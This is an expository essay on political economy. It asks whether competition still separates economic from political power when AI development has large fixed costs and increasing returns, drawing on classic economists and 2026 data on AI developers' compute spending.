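# Do Competitive Markets Still Limit Private Power When AI Brings Increasing Returns?

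## The argument that markets make ambition harmless

Political economists have argued since the eighteenth century that commerce protects people from those who would like to rule them. Some people want power over others, and no society has managed to remove that desire. A market economy gives them profit to pursue instead. In business they are constrained by competitors, employees who can resign, customers who can shop elsewhere and a government they do not own. A person can grow very rich under these conditions and still have little say over how anyone else lives.

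The argument depends on keeping market power separate from political power. Market power is the ability to charge more, pay less or offer worse service or terms than a competitive market would allow, without losing business to rivals. Political power is the ability to make or influence binding rules, or to command force. Parliaments and armies have it, and so does a private person whose money decides what a parliament enacts. A person who refuses a government's terms may lose their property or liberty, rather than just the purchase they would lose by refusing a seller's.

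The developer of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable available at a given time, must spend a very large sum on computing capacity, data and research before making the first sale. Serving each additional customer then costs very little by comparison, so a developer with more customers can spread the initial cost over more sales and afford to build a stronger successor. This advantage of size is a case of what economists call increasing returns, and it could leave too few rivals for the old argument to work.

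### Keynes on money-making as an outlet

The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave a well-known modern statement of the argument in the last chapter of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), in a discussion of inequality. He had just argued that the growth of capital does not depend on the savings of the rich, which in his view removed one of the chief justifications for great fortunes. He still thought that significant inequalities had a social and psychological justification, though not inequalities as large as those of his day.

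Part of that justification was that some valuable activities need the motive of money-making. The other part was that people with dangerous drives, if they cannot satisfy them by getting rich, may turn to cruelty, to what Keynes called "the reckless pursuit of personal power and authority", or to other kinds of self-aggrandisement. He thought it better for a man to "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens".

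This assumes that the wish to dominate is general enough for a fortune to satisfy it. Keynes knew the opposite view, that people gather wealth in order to rule with it, and replied that "sometimes at least it is an alternative". This modest claim is consistent with nine in ten rich people having no interest in ruling, or only one in ten. Keynes gave no evidence on how often it holds, for what sort of person, or up to what size of fortune.

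Keynes also thought that much lower stakes in the game of money-making would serve just as well once the players were used to them, and that a prudent state would let the game go on "subject to rules and limitations". Later in the chapter he remarked that financiers and entrepreneurs are so fond of their craft that they would work for far less. His version of the argument therefore supports letting people be rich and taxing them heavily, but not letting fortunes grow without limit. If a moderate fortune satisfies ambition as well as a vast one, the extra money does not make the public safer, and may make it less safe, because a larger fortune can pay for more influence.

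### Sweet commerce and its early doubters

Keynes was reviving an idea almost two centuries old. The economist Albert Hirschman traced its history in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) and returned to it in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982). The writers he studied assumed they had to deal with people as they are, since religion and moral teaching had largely failed to improve them. They looked for a motive strong enough to restrain the violent passions. They found it in interest, which came to mean the steady desire for gain, because people who hope to make money in the future have a reason to behave predictably now.

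The French political philosopher Montesquieu and the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart expected the growth of markets to restrain rulers. In Hirschman's 1977 account, Montesquieu attributed much of this restraint to the bill of exchange, a written order to pay. It let merchants hold their wealth in a form that a king could not easily find and that they could send abroad, so a king who plundered his merchants would soon have none. Steuart compared the modern economy to a watch so delicate that a rough hand would break it at once, and he thought this delicacy restrained despotism better than anything before it.

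Commerce was also supposed to improve ordinary citizens, a thesis known as *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce. Montesquieu called it almost a general rule that where manners are gentle there is trade, and where there is trade manners are gentle. Hirschman found that eighteenth-century writers said little about how this happened. The fullest account he found was in Samuel Ricard's handbook of commerce, which first appeared in 1704 and went through new editions for some eighty years. Ricard's merchant learns to be honest, prudent and reserved because he depends on the good opinion of people he may deal with later, and he avoids scandal for fear of damaging his credit. Hirschman noted that this involves some hypocrisy. Ricard's mechanism also works only on a merchant who needs other people's custom, so it doesn't restrain one whose customers have nowhere else to go.

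Montesquieu and Steuart also wrote with kings in mind as the power to restrain. In their account, the merchant needs protection and gets it by being able to move his wealth elsewhere. But when the merchant is the stronger party, this mobility adds to his power, since a government that fears a large firm will leave has a reason to give the firm what it wants. Hirschman also found it strange, in the 1977 book, that writers spoke so readily of gentle commerce while the slave trade was at its peak. Enslaved people did not have the protection of being able to take their custom or labour elsewhere.

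Hirschman's book gives particular attention to two early doubters, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, author of *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), and Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*. Ferguson feared that people who had grown rich and dreaded losing their wealth would come to value quiet above liberty and would accept a ruler who promised it. Hirschman saw what this implied for Steuart's argument. If the economy is as delicate as a watch, the need to keep it running can be a reason to restrain the public as well as the king. Tocqueville thought that citizens absorbed in their private fortunes come to see public duties as a nuisance, so a small group with political ambitions meets little resistance.

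Both objections concern people Keynes left out of his passage. Money-making draws some would-be tyrants away from politics, but it also draws away many of the people who would have opposed them. A few ambitious men who stay in politics may then find it easier to take power. Whether a commercial society is safer on balance depends on which effect is larger, and the sweet-commerce writers had no way to tell.

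A later line of criticism holds that markets wear away the morals on which they depend. Hirschman treated the economist Fred Hirsch, who published *Social Limits to Growth* in 1976, as its most recent exponent. Hirsch argued that the officials who manage a modern economy have to act in the general interest, but a system that runs on self-interest can't produce that motive and depends on what remains of earlier moral codes. If Hirsch was right, a society that teaches everyone to think like a trader will in time have officials who think like traders too, and private interests will be able to buy some of them. Hirschman was sceptical of the simpler stories in which capitalism destroys itself. He also observed that this criticism and the argument it opposes had developed at great length with almost no contact between them.

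### Hayek and Friedman on divided power

In the twentieth century the argument came to depend less on character and more on the division of power among many owners. Its opponents also changed. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944) argued against central planning, and when he discussed private power he mostly compared it with the power of a planning state.

Advocates of planning had said that a central board would hold no more power than private boards of directors already exercised collectively. Hayek called this a play on words, because directors who act independently have no collective power that anyone can use. He argued that combining their separate powers in one body creates a power that did not exist before, so dividing power among many people reduces the total amount. He conceded that economic power in private hands can be "an instrument of coercion", but said it is "never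 exclusive or complete power", because the person on the other side can deal with somebody else.

Hayek wrote that a multimillionaire who is his neighbour and perhaps his employer has much less power over him than the most minor official who wields the coercive power of the state and decides whether and how he may live or work. He also argued that a member of a small religious or racial minority who owns nothing is freer where other members of his community own property, and can therefore offer him a job, than where everyone holds a nominal share in common property and no individual can hire.

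Hayek himself recognized that this protection exists only while control of the means of production is divided among many people who act independently. If the boards of directors combined, he wrote, competition would end and a planned economy would take its place. He also thought that whoever controlled all the means of production would have complete power over everyone else. Hayek had governments and dictators in mind, but his reasoning applies equally to a private company that came to control most of what a country produces.

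Milton Friedman (1962) stated the political side of the case most directly in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that competitive capitalism promotes political freedom because it separates economic power from political power and "enables the one to offset the other". Within the market, consumers are protected from any one seller because they can buy from others, and employees are protected from any one employer because they can work for others, so no official has to supervise these dealings.

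Friedman began with a simple model in which households each produce what they need and trade only when both sides gain. Any household can refuse a bad bargain and go back to providing for itself. He held that the central feature of this model, voluntary cooperation, survives in an economy with firms and money, provided that enterprises are private and individuals are effectively free to enter or refuse any particular exchange. The household's fallback is less secure in such an economy. An office worker who refuses every job on offer cannot go home and grow enough food, so the worker's protection depends almost entirely on there being another employer. Friedman recognised the general problem, and he listed monopoly among the most difficult cases because it denies people alternatives to a particular exchange.

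In a shorter essay, also called *Capitalism and Freedom*, which Liberty Fund republished in 1981, Friedman gave a further reason to expect economic power to stay divided. He suggested that the total amount of political power is roughly fixed. A country cannot very well have two presidents, and when a central government gains power, local governments tend to lose it. Wealth has no fixed total, so a country can gain a millionaire without losing one elsewhere, and economic power can have many more independent centres. Friedman offered this as speculation in an area where he had "little competence". His argument does not account for market shares, which always add up to one hundred per cent. When a firm's power comes more from its position in an industry than from its wealth, one firm's gain is another's loss.

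Neither man claimed that private enterprise guarantees freedom. Friedman called capitalism a necessary condition for it and "clearly" not a sufficient one. He cited Fascist Italy and Spain, Germany at various times, Japan before the two world wars and tsarist Russia before the first. Private firms did most of the producing in all of these countries, but people were not politically free. He thought private property still left them better off than people under a fully totalitarian state, since some of the tsar's subjects, for example, could change jobs without asking the authorities. But these cases show that owners of private wealth may be unable or unwilling to resist a state. Owners may also have too much influence over the state. The economist John Komlos, writing on Hayek's book about seventy years after its publication, counted very large corporations and billionaires among the threats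 to freedom because they can use their influence on elections and government to change the rules of the market in their own favour.

### Four checks and what each one needs

The argument contains four checks on private power, any of which can fail while the others hold. A small business illustrates all four. Suppose a woman owns the largest bakery in a town and likes to be in charge.

Keynes described the check of diversion, in which people who might have sought power over others put their ambition into making money instead. The baker, who might have gone into politics and become a domineering mayor, opens a third shop. For this to happen, business has to be open to people like her and offer rewards that do not depend on political favour. Hayek pointed out that where the state decides who gets what, a share in directing the state becomes "the only power worth having". Diversion also requires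 the baker to find the third shop satisfying, which no institution can arrange.

Rivalry is the limit that competitors and new entrants place on how large and secure any one firm becomes. If a baker raises her prices by a third, her customers go to the supermarket, or somebody rents an empty shop and starts baking. Even a town with one bakery can have rivalry if entry is feasible, which means that a newcomer can borrow the price of an oven, buy flour on similar terms and make a loaf at about the same cost while still small. Under increasing returns, a small newcomer can't match the established firm's costs.

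Exit means that workers and customers who are badly treated can leave for another employer or seller. An apprentice whose baker shouts at her, for example, can take a job in a hotel kitchen. Hayek admitted that following one's inclinations in a competitive society may require large sacrifices, which to many may appear too large. But exit is possible only if there is somewhere to go and the person leaving is wanted there. The second requirement is easy to overlook because in most economies so far employers have needed workers and sellers have needed buyers. It makes exit different from rivalry. Ten bakeries may compete fiercely for customers, but that doesn't help an apprentice if all ten have replaced their apprentices with machines.

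Separation puts private wealth and state power in different hands, so the holders of each can resist the other. A food inspector can close a baker's kitchen, however much bread she sells, and the baker can criticize the mayor in the local newspaper without losing her licence. This requires officials she cannot buy and courts that will protect her property from officials.

Rivalry supports two of the other checks, exit and separation. It supports exit by providing most of the other employers and sellers people could turn to. It supports separation because a hundred firms with conflicting interests will find it harder than a single firm to settle on what they want from a government.

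Diversion, by contrast, gives little protection on its own, and none against a person who can use money to buy political power. Suppose that a man who would like to govern his country spends twenty years building a company. The country may well be safer during those years. But if his fortune can then pay for legislators, a television network or armed men, he returns to his first ambition with far better means than he had at the start. Keynes's "sometimes" therefore covers only people who never return to their political ambitions.

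Success in business may even select for people who want to dominate others. If those with the strongest wish to dominate also work hardest at getting rich, then in a society where diversion works well, many of the largest fortunes will belong to the people whose ambition Keynes hoped to divert. Separation therefore matters more when diversion works better.

Separating economic from political power is difficult because private wealth must be strong enough to resist the state but too weak to take it over. A baker can do little against a hostile government, whereas a company with the revenue of a small country can do a great deal, some of it harmful. The many independent centres of economic power that Friedman described would ease this difficulty, because together they could pay for newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties without any one of them being able to buy the government. But they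 can do this only while rivalry, or something else, keeps them numerous.

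## How increasing returns let one firm pull ahead

A market can support many bakeries, but competition is harder to sustain among firms whose products cost a lot to develop and very little to copy, such as software, medicines and films. Competition in these markets can drive some firms out.

### Average cost and the price war

Suppose a firm must spend a fixed amount F before it can sell anything, and then a further amount c on each unit it sells. If it sells q units, its average cost is:

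AC = F/q + c

A firm's average cost is F/q + c, where F is its fixed cost, q is the number of units it sells, and c is its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. As sales grow, F/q shrinks. Suppose F is $10 billion and c is $1. A firm that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2, while one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $6. At any price between the two, the larger firm makes a profit and the smaller one loses money, even if its staff are just as able and its product just as good. At $4, the larger firm makes $20 billion and the smaller one loses $4 billion. The larger firm can then spend its profit on improving the product or cutting the price, either of which will attract more of the smaller firm's customers.

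Together the two firms spend $32 billion to supply 12 billion units. A single firm could supply the same amount for $22 billion, because it would pay the fixed cost only once. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it at lower total cost than two or more could. The term describes only costs, not whether one firm will take over or what it will charge if it does.

Two firms of equal size can also lose money. Suppose each sells 6 billion units of an identical product. Both break even at a price of about $2.67, their average cost. But each has already spent its $10 billion, so it gains from any extra sale that brings in more than $1. If one firm cuts its price to $2.60 and wins every customer, it makes a profit of about $9 billion and the other loses its whole investment. The other firm would do better to charge $2.50. Each has a reason to keep undercutting until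 the price reaches $1, when sales contribute nothing towards F and each firm loses $10 billion.

Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra (2024) judged in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI developers were close to it in November 2024, when many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Customers benefit while such prices last, but a firm charging them cannot fund its next product from sales, so it needs patient investors or profits from another business.

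A firm that expects a price war will not spend $10 billion to enter a market where another firm has already spent that much. Fewer firms enter when they expect tougher price competition afterward, so the prospect of intense competition may leave a market with just one seller, charging far more than its costs. Two established firms can survive if they avoid a price war, for instance by differentiating their products or colluding.

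Dominant firms often have economies of scale, a first-mover advantage and a monopoly profit together, but none of these implies the others. Economies of scale mean that average cost falls as output rises, whoever the producer is. A first-mover advantage comes from having started earlier, as when customers already know a brand and find switching inconvenient. A seller earns a monopoly profit when it can keep its price above average cost, which includes a normal return to investors, without losing the business to rivals. For example, a latecomer with rich backers can build at full scale from the start and overtake the pioneer. A courtier with a royal licence to be the only seller of playing cards can earn a monopoly profit without economies of scale.

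Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers that had models better than the original GPT-4 by late 2024. A year earlier, GPT-4 had been well ahead of its competitors. Its developer, OpenAI, still had a significant lead in users and revenue, which they attributed to its being first to market.

### How early chance can decide the winner

The average-cost example begins with one firm already ahead. The English economist Alfred Marshall saw that when several firms have falling costs, one eventually takes the market, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". In a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur modeled how a lead might arise. He published the model in a journal in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

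In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each buyer chooses the technology that is worth more to him at that moment and keeps it. R buyers naturally prefer A, S buyers naturally prefer B, and the next buyer is equally likely to be either type. Both technologies improve with use, so the value of each to a buyer also depends on how many people have already adopted it (n_A for A and n_B for B).

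| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The a and b terms are the two technologies' values to each type before anyone has adopted them, so a_R is larger than b_R and a_S is smaller than b_S. The positive numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption of a technology adds to its value.

At first every R buyer takes A and every S buyer takes B. A's lead, n_A − n_B, goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if on the toss of a coin. But an S buyer will give up B once a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B, which means once:

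n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

The right-hand side is the strength of the S buyers' natural preference divided by the value of one extra adopter. Suppose an S buyer values B at 10 and A at 6, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5. The preference of 4 is worth eight adopters, so S buyers switch to A once it is nine ahead. R buyers already choose A, so from then on everybody buys A and each sale increases its lead. If R buyers prefer A equally strongly, B takes the whole market once it is nine ahead.

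With an unlimited supply of buyers, the lead will eventually reach one of these two limits. In this example it takes 81 purchases on average. An observer who knows all the costs and tastes can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one. Small early events have large effects. If three more R buyers than S buyers happen to arrive at the start, A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds. Once A has won, even a thousand S buyers in a row would not reverse the outcome.

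Arthur contrasted this with technologies that become more expensive as more people adopt them, such as hydroelectric power, where builders use the best dam sites first. Buyers then move towards whichever technology is behind, and in the model the market settles close to an even split regardless of who arrived first.

Natural preferences affect the odds. If R buyers liked A so much that B needed a lead of 18 to win them over, A would win two times out of three, but B would still win the rest.

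An inferior technology can also win without luck. Suppose identical buyers choose between technologies A and B. A starts out worth 10 and gains 1 for every thousand adopters, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after him. With 2,000 adopters, A is worth 12, but B would have been worth 14 with the same number. No buyer has made a mistake, because none has a reason to accept an early version of B so that later buyers can have a better one.

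This is harder to show in a real market. Arthur's best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in the 1870s to stop his typewriter from jamming. Arthur mentioned reports that the Dvorak layout of 1932 was 35 per cent faster, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed such reports in 1990, arguing that the trials behind them were poor. Arthur was more cautious about cars. He thought petrol had gained a decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it as thoroughly. Nobody can be sure, because they never did. Rivalry, though, depends less on whether the best product won than on whether the others can come back.

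Arthur's results apply only in part to companies because his model assumes that nobody owns A or B, so nobody sets their prices or promotes them. A company that owns its product and understands the model will sell below cost at first to build a lead. The outcome then depends less on chance and more on who can afford the early losses.

The results also depend on the technologies continuing to improve with use. Arthur noted that if both stop improving, they can share the market, because buyers' natural preferences start to matter again. Differences between buyers also help technologies share a market. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, did so up to the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but needed a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different cottons.

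### Networks and learning

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge. Network effects are a source of increasing returns on the demand side. A small rival with an equally good product has less to offer because fewer people use it, even if the larger firm has no cost advantage.

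Network effects also make buyers care about which product will be popular later. A person choosing a messaging service wants the one that friends will be using next year. Arthur thought that expectations about which standard would prevail could be self-fulfilling, even when people had little basis for them. Firms therefore have a reason to look like winners early, for example by publicising their user numbers or announcing products long before they are ready.

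The effect is weaker if people can easily use two networks at once, or if users of one can reach users of the other. In most countries, telephone companies have to connect one another's calls, so a small company's subscribers can call everyone. Without that rule, the largest company would have a strong advantage.

Learning by doing is another source of the same feedback, because firms get better at making a product as they make more of it. Suppose the cost per unit falls by 20 per cent each time a firm's total past output doubles. A firm that has made 8,000 aircraft parts would have about half the unit cost of one that has made 1,000. Users learn too, and their experience goes into later designs. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once the first designs had spent time in the air.

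Learning from production gives a first mover a more durable advantage than ordinary economies of scale do. With enough money, a new firm can build a factory as large as the leader's, but it cannot buy ten years of production experience. Knowledge does leak out when employees change jobs or rivals take a product apart, and a latecomer can then learn in one year what took the pioneer ten.

### Competition for a market with one seller

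Economists have given several reasons why a single seller might still face effective competition. In "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968), Harold Demsetz disputed the assumption that a natural monopoly must lead to monopoly prices. He drew on the nineteenth-century English reformer Edwin Chadwick, who had distinguished competition within a field from competition for the field. Firms can compete for the right to serve a market even if only one of them can serve it at a time. A town that needs a water supply can award the contract to the company that bids the lowest price for residents. In the earlier example, a firm that supplies all 12 billion units covers its costs at about $1.83. If enough firms bid and do not collude, the winning price should be close to that.

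The difficulty comes after the award, when costs change and the parties have to renegotiate. By then the company has built the pipes and the competing bidders have left. In 1976, Oliver Williamson described a company that had won a cable-television franchise in Oakland, California, with a low bid and soon asked for better terms. When the contract expires, the company that holds the pipes and knows the customers also has an advantage over new bidders.

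Most markets have no official auction, so firms bid for them by charging little or nothing in the early years and hoping to recover the money later. Arduini (2019), in *Death of an old star…evolution of a new one*, pointed out that network effects can weaken competition within a market while increasing competition for it. Customers who arrive during the contest may receive most of the future monopoly profit as low prices, which later customers pay for. Low profits therefore do not show that a firm lacks power. A firm that spends all its expected profit on winning may earn only a normal return over its lifetime, but it still ends up as the only seller and can decide whom to serve and on what terms.

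### Contestable markets and sunk costs

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, presented a theory, developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig, that the threat of entry can discipline even a single seller. In a perfectly contestable market, a newcomer can produce as cheaply and as well as the established firm, and can recover all its entry costs when it leaves. It uses the established firm's current prices to judge whether entry will be profitable. Such a market is vulnerable to hit-and-run entry, in which a firm enters, undercuts the seller, takes a profit and leaves before prices change.

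Suppose the $10 billion in the example is a year's rent on equipment that anyone can hire by the week. A single seller supplies all 12 billion units at $3 each. A newcomer can hire the same equipment for a month, charge $2.90 and take the customers. If the seller then cuts its price, the newcomer can return the equipment without a loss. The seller can prevent this only by charging no more than its average cost of $1.83, so it earns no monopoly profit even though the market remains a natural monopoly.

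Now suppose the $10 billion paid for research with no resale value. This is a sunk cost, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. The established firm has already paid it and would rather cut its price towards $1 than lose its customers. A newcomer who expects this will stay away, even if the established firm is charging $5 today. The fixed cost and economies of scale are the same in both cases, but the single seller has lasting market power only in the second, because the cost is sunk.

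Baumol said that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable and that he meant the theory mainly as a benchmark. There is some evidence for the theory. Kessides and Tang, in *Sunk Costs, Market Contestability, and the Size Distribution of Firms*, found that firms are closer together in size in industries with low sunk costs, as the theory predicts, because the threat of entry makes inefficient sizes hard to sustain. That does not establish that a lone seller keeps its prices down. In a 1987 study of American airline routes, Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston found that potential competitors had less effect on fares than actual ones, even though airlines had seemed a promising case for the theory because an aeroplane can move to another route.

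People also use the word "contestable" more loosely, for any market that a determined newcomer can enter. Korinek and Vipra called frontier AI contestable in this sense. Their example was xAI, Elon Musk's company, which had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. They said the market was open to someone willing to spend enough. xAI's entry showed that a very rich newcomer could catch up quickly. It was not hit-and-run entry, because a developer that leaves can resell its chips but cannot recover most of what it spent training a model.

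### Creative destruction

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that competition from new products, technologies and ways of organising a business matters more than competition between firms that sell the same thing, because it threatens a firm's existence as well as its profit margin. He called this process creative destruction, and thought it made firms behave better even before such a threat appeared. He also defended temporary monopoly profits, arguing that firms would often not pay for innovation without them.

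Creative destruction can remove a scale advantage that no direct competitor could match. The firm with the world's lowest cost per roll of photographic film gained little from it once people bought digital cameras. An early lead in a network can disappear too. Myspace was ahead before Facebook, and Yahoo and AltaVista were ahead before Google, although the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, a short summary of Arthur's work, cites Facebook and Google as firms that got ahead and went on to dominate. Those markets were still growing fast, and most of their eventual users had not yet chosen.

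A leader may also be slow to replace its own product, as Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962. Suppose the leader earns $10 billion a year and would earn $12 billion with a better product. Introducing it would add only $2 billion a year to the leader's earnings, while a newcomer who displaced the leader would gain the full $12 billion.

The leader can respond by buying the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the leader will often pay more for an invention than it is worth to anyone else. Suppose the newcomer would take only part of the market, earning $5 billion a year and leaving the old leader with $3 billion. If the leader owned the invention, it would earn $12 billion a year instead of $3 billion, so the invention is worth $9 billion a year to it. The newcomer should accept anything above $5 billion a year. The leader loses this advantage if the new product would make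 the old one worthless, because each side then has $12 billion a year at stake. Schumpeter's process is therefore more reliable when change is abrupt than when it is gradual and leaves the leader time and money to buy its challengers.

It also requires that newcomers can get what they need to build the new product. Moggi argues in *The AI Regime* (2026) that concentration in AI results from the technology itself. Developers have improved their models mainly by using more computing power and data, and firms that already have these build up advantages over time. This argument depends on the direction research has taken, and a much cheaper way of improving models would weaken it.

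### Why a growing market can stay concentrated

In the simplest version of a theory by the economist John Sutton, a larger market has room for more firms, but the number of firms grows more slowly than the market. That number is the square root of S/σ, where S is customers' total spending and σ is the sunk cost of entry. With an entry cost of $10 billion and spending of $90 billion, there is room for three firms. If spending quadruples to $360 billion, there is room for six.

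Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why this often doesn't happen. In some industries the technology determines the sunk cost, since a plant of a certain kind costs about the same for everyone. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, and he called these sunk costs endogenous. Suppose that $5 billion of research would make a product worth 50 cents more to each customer. A firm that sells 2 billion units would waste money on it, because the improvement is worth only $1 billion to its customers. For a firm that sells 20 billion units, it is worth $10 billion. As the market grows, firms therefore spend more on quality, and any firm that doesn't will lose its customers. If the market and the sunk cost both quadruple, the formula gives three firms, as before.

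Whether one firm can pull ahead depends on what it costs to supply a better product once a firm has developed it. Shaked and Sutton (1983) showed in *Natural Oligopolies* that price competition can limit the number of surviving firms, however low fixed costs are, if products differ in quality. If the best product costs hardly more per unit to supply than an inferior one, its maker can charge so little that nobody will buy the inferior product at a price that covers its cost. But if better quality raises the cost of every unit, cheap products survive because some customers will not pay for the better ones.

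Berry and Waldfogel (2002), in *Product Quality and Market Size*, compared newspapers with restaurants. A newspaper improves by hiring more reporters, whose salaries are the same however many copies it sells. A restaurant improves largely through better ingredients and more staff time for each meal. In their data, American metropolitan areas averaged about three daily newspapers and 472 restaurants. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and reaches 10,000 when one product has the whole market. The average was 6,922 for newspapers and 162 for restaurants.

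These averages fit Sutton's theory, but restaurants also differ in cuisine and location, so there would be many of them anyway. The New York area is more informative because it is so large. It had 18 daily newspapers in late 2001, most of them confined to particular suburbs, and the *New York Times* still had about a quarter of total circulation. Sutton's evidence came from twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Berry and Waldfogel found it highly suggestive but noted that countries differ in much more than the size of their markets.

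Sutton's theory predicts a minimum level of concentration, but it does not predict that one firm will take the whole market. Several firms may keep up with one another as they improve quality.

### One winner, a few survivors or a change of leader

A market tips to one firm if the advantage of size continues until that firm serves nearly everyone. In many industries, the advantage stops growing much sooner. Baumol reported that studies of firms' costs found that average cost typically falls at first and then stays level over some range of output. If a firm reaches its lowest average cost at 10,000 units a year and customers buy 50,000, five firms can supply the market at that cost. Tipping is also more likely when customers want much the same thing and find it inconvenient to use two products, and when rivals cannot copy what the leader has learned.

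A stable oligopoly, a market with a few lasting sellers, is likely when the advantages of size run out earlier or customers have different needs. Sunk costs can help preserve one because, although they discourage newcomers, they also discourage firms from leaving. A firm that has already paid for its plant will keep running it as long as the price covers its marginal cost. Lieberman's *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* studied 31 chemical products and found more producers where sunk costs were larger relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. These were standard chemicals, so the producers were not competing to improve quality in the way Sutton described. Customers in an oligopoly can still switch sellers, although a few sellers who know one another well may learn to avoid cutting prices.

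Leaders replace one another when each new generation of products makes the previous investment obsolete and several firms can afford to develop the next one. How long each leader lasts matters because a firm that dominates for forty years has more time to turn its market power into political power than one that dominates for four. Schumpeter's theory does not predict how long a leader will last. A leader is likely to last longer if success in one generation gives it what it needs for the next. Expertise in making photographic film was of little use in making digital cameras. But a firm whose current product supplies the money, data and skilled staff to develop the next one starts each generation ahead of its rivals.

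## Compute and data as sources of scale in AI

An AI developer spends most of its money on compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs its models. It also needs training data and researchers who know how to train models. A successful model helps its developer get more of all three, but the size of the resulting lead depends on what a newcomer would have to pay for them.

### What a developer pays for

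Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a general-purpose model into three parts. Pre-training, a fixed cost, produces the model from an enormous amount of text and other material. Fine-tuning, a much smaller fixed cost, adapts the model to a particular use, such as answering medical questions. Only the cost of inference, or running the model for customers, grows with sales. In November 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) that its GPT-4o model generated, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

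One pre-trained model can serve many industries, which gives developers economies of scope, meaning that one firm can supply several products for less than separate firms could. Suppose pre-training costs $10 billion and each fine-tuning costs $200 million. A developer that serves 20 industries spends $14 billion, or $700 million for each. Twenty specialists that each pre-trained their own model would spend $204 billion in total. A maker of legal software will therefore build on another firm's model, and industries that once had separate suppliers may come to depend on the same few developers. Customers have some bargaining power, because a hospital or a manufacturer often owns the records that a developer would need for fine-tuning.

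Each use of an AI model costs more than a use of ordinary software, because every answer takes time on an expensive chip, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. Serving twice as many people takes roughly twice as many chips, so the larger the share of that compute that went to serving customers, the less Anthropic gains from being large.

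Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to pay for compute years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. A developer pays for reserved chips even when they are idle, so it would rather sell their time cheaply than not at all. Spare capacity therefore pushes developers towards a price war in which nobody recovers the fixed cost, but they have no such reason to cut prices when the chips are fully booked.

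Skilled researchers are scarce too, and they tend to go where the compute is. Korinek and Vipra noted that newcomers often have to hire people away from the leaders and pay them more to move. Universities are losing the people who would train new researchers, as the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. The leaders can also afford to outbid almost anyone. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put annual revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. But companies have less control over researchers than over data centres, because researchers can resign and start a competitor, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

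### The price of a place at the frontier

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. If that growth continued, the final run for a comparable model in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion.

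The leading American developers do not publish the cost of individual models, so their total spending is a better guide. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. Forlini reported that Anthropic had committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure in the future. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

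A newcomer can rent data centre capacity instead of building its own before it starts. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have AI businesses of their own.

In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic's case to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But Anthropic already had billions of dollars in sales. A newcomer would need to raise similar sums without any, which probably restricts entry to governments, very large companies and a few famous founders.

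Rising costs would matter less if the market grew just as fast. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. By Sutton's formula, if customers' spending and the sunk cost of entry both grow three- or fourfold a year, the market has room for about as many frontier developers as before. The comparison is rough, because two companies' sales are not the whole market and some of their compute is used to serve customers instead of training models.

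### Compute or secret methods

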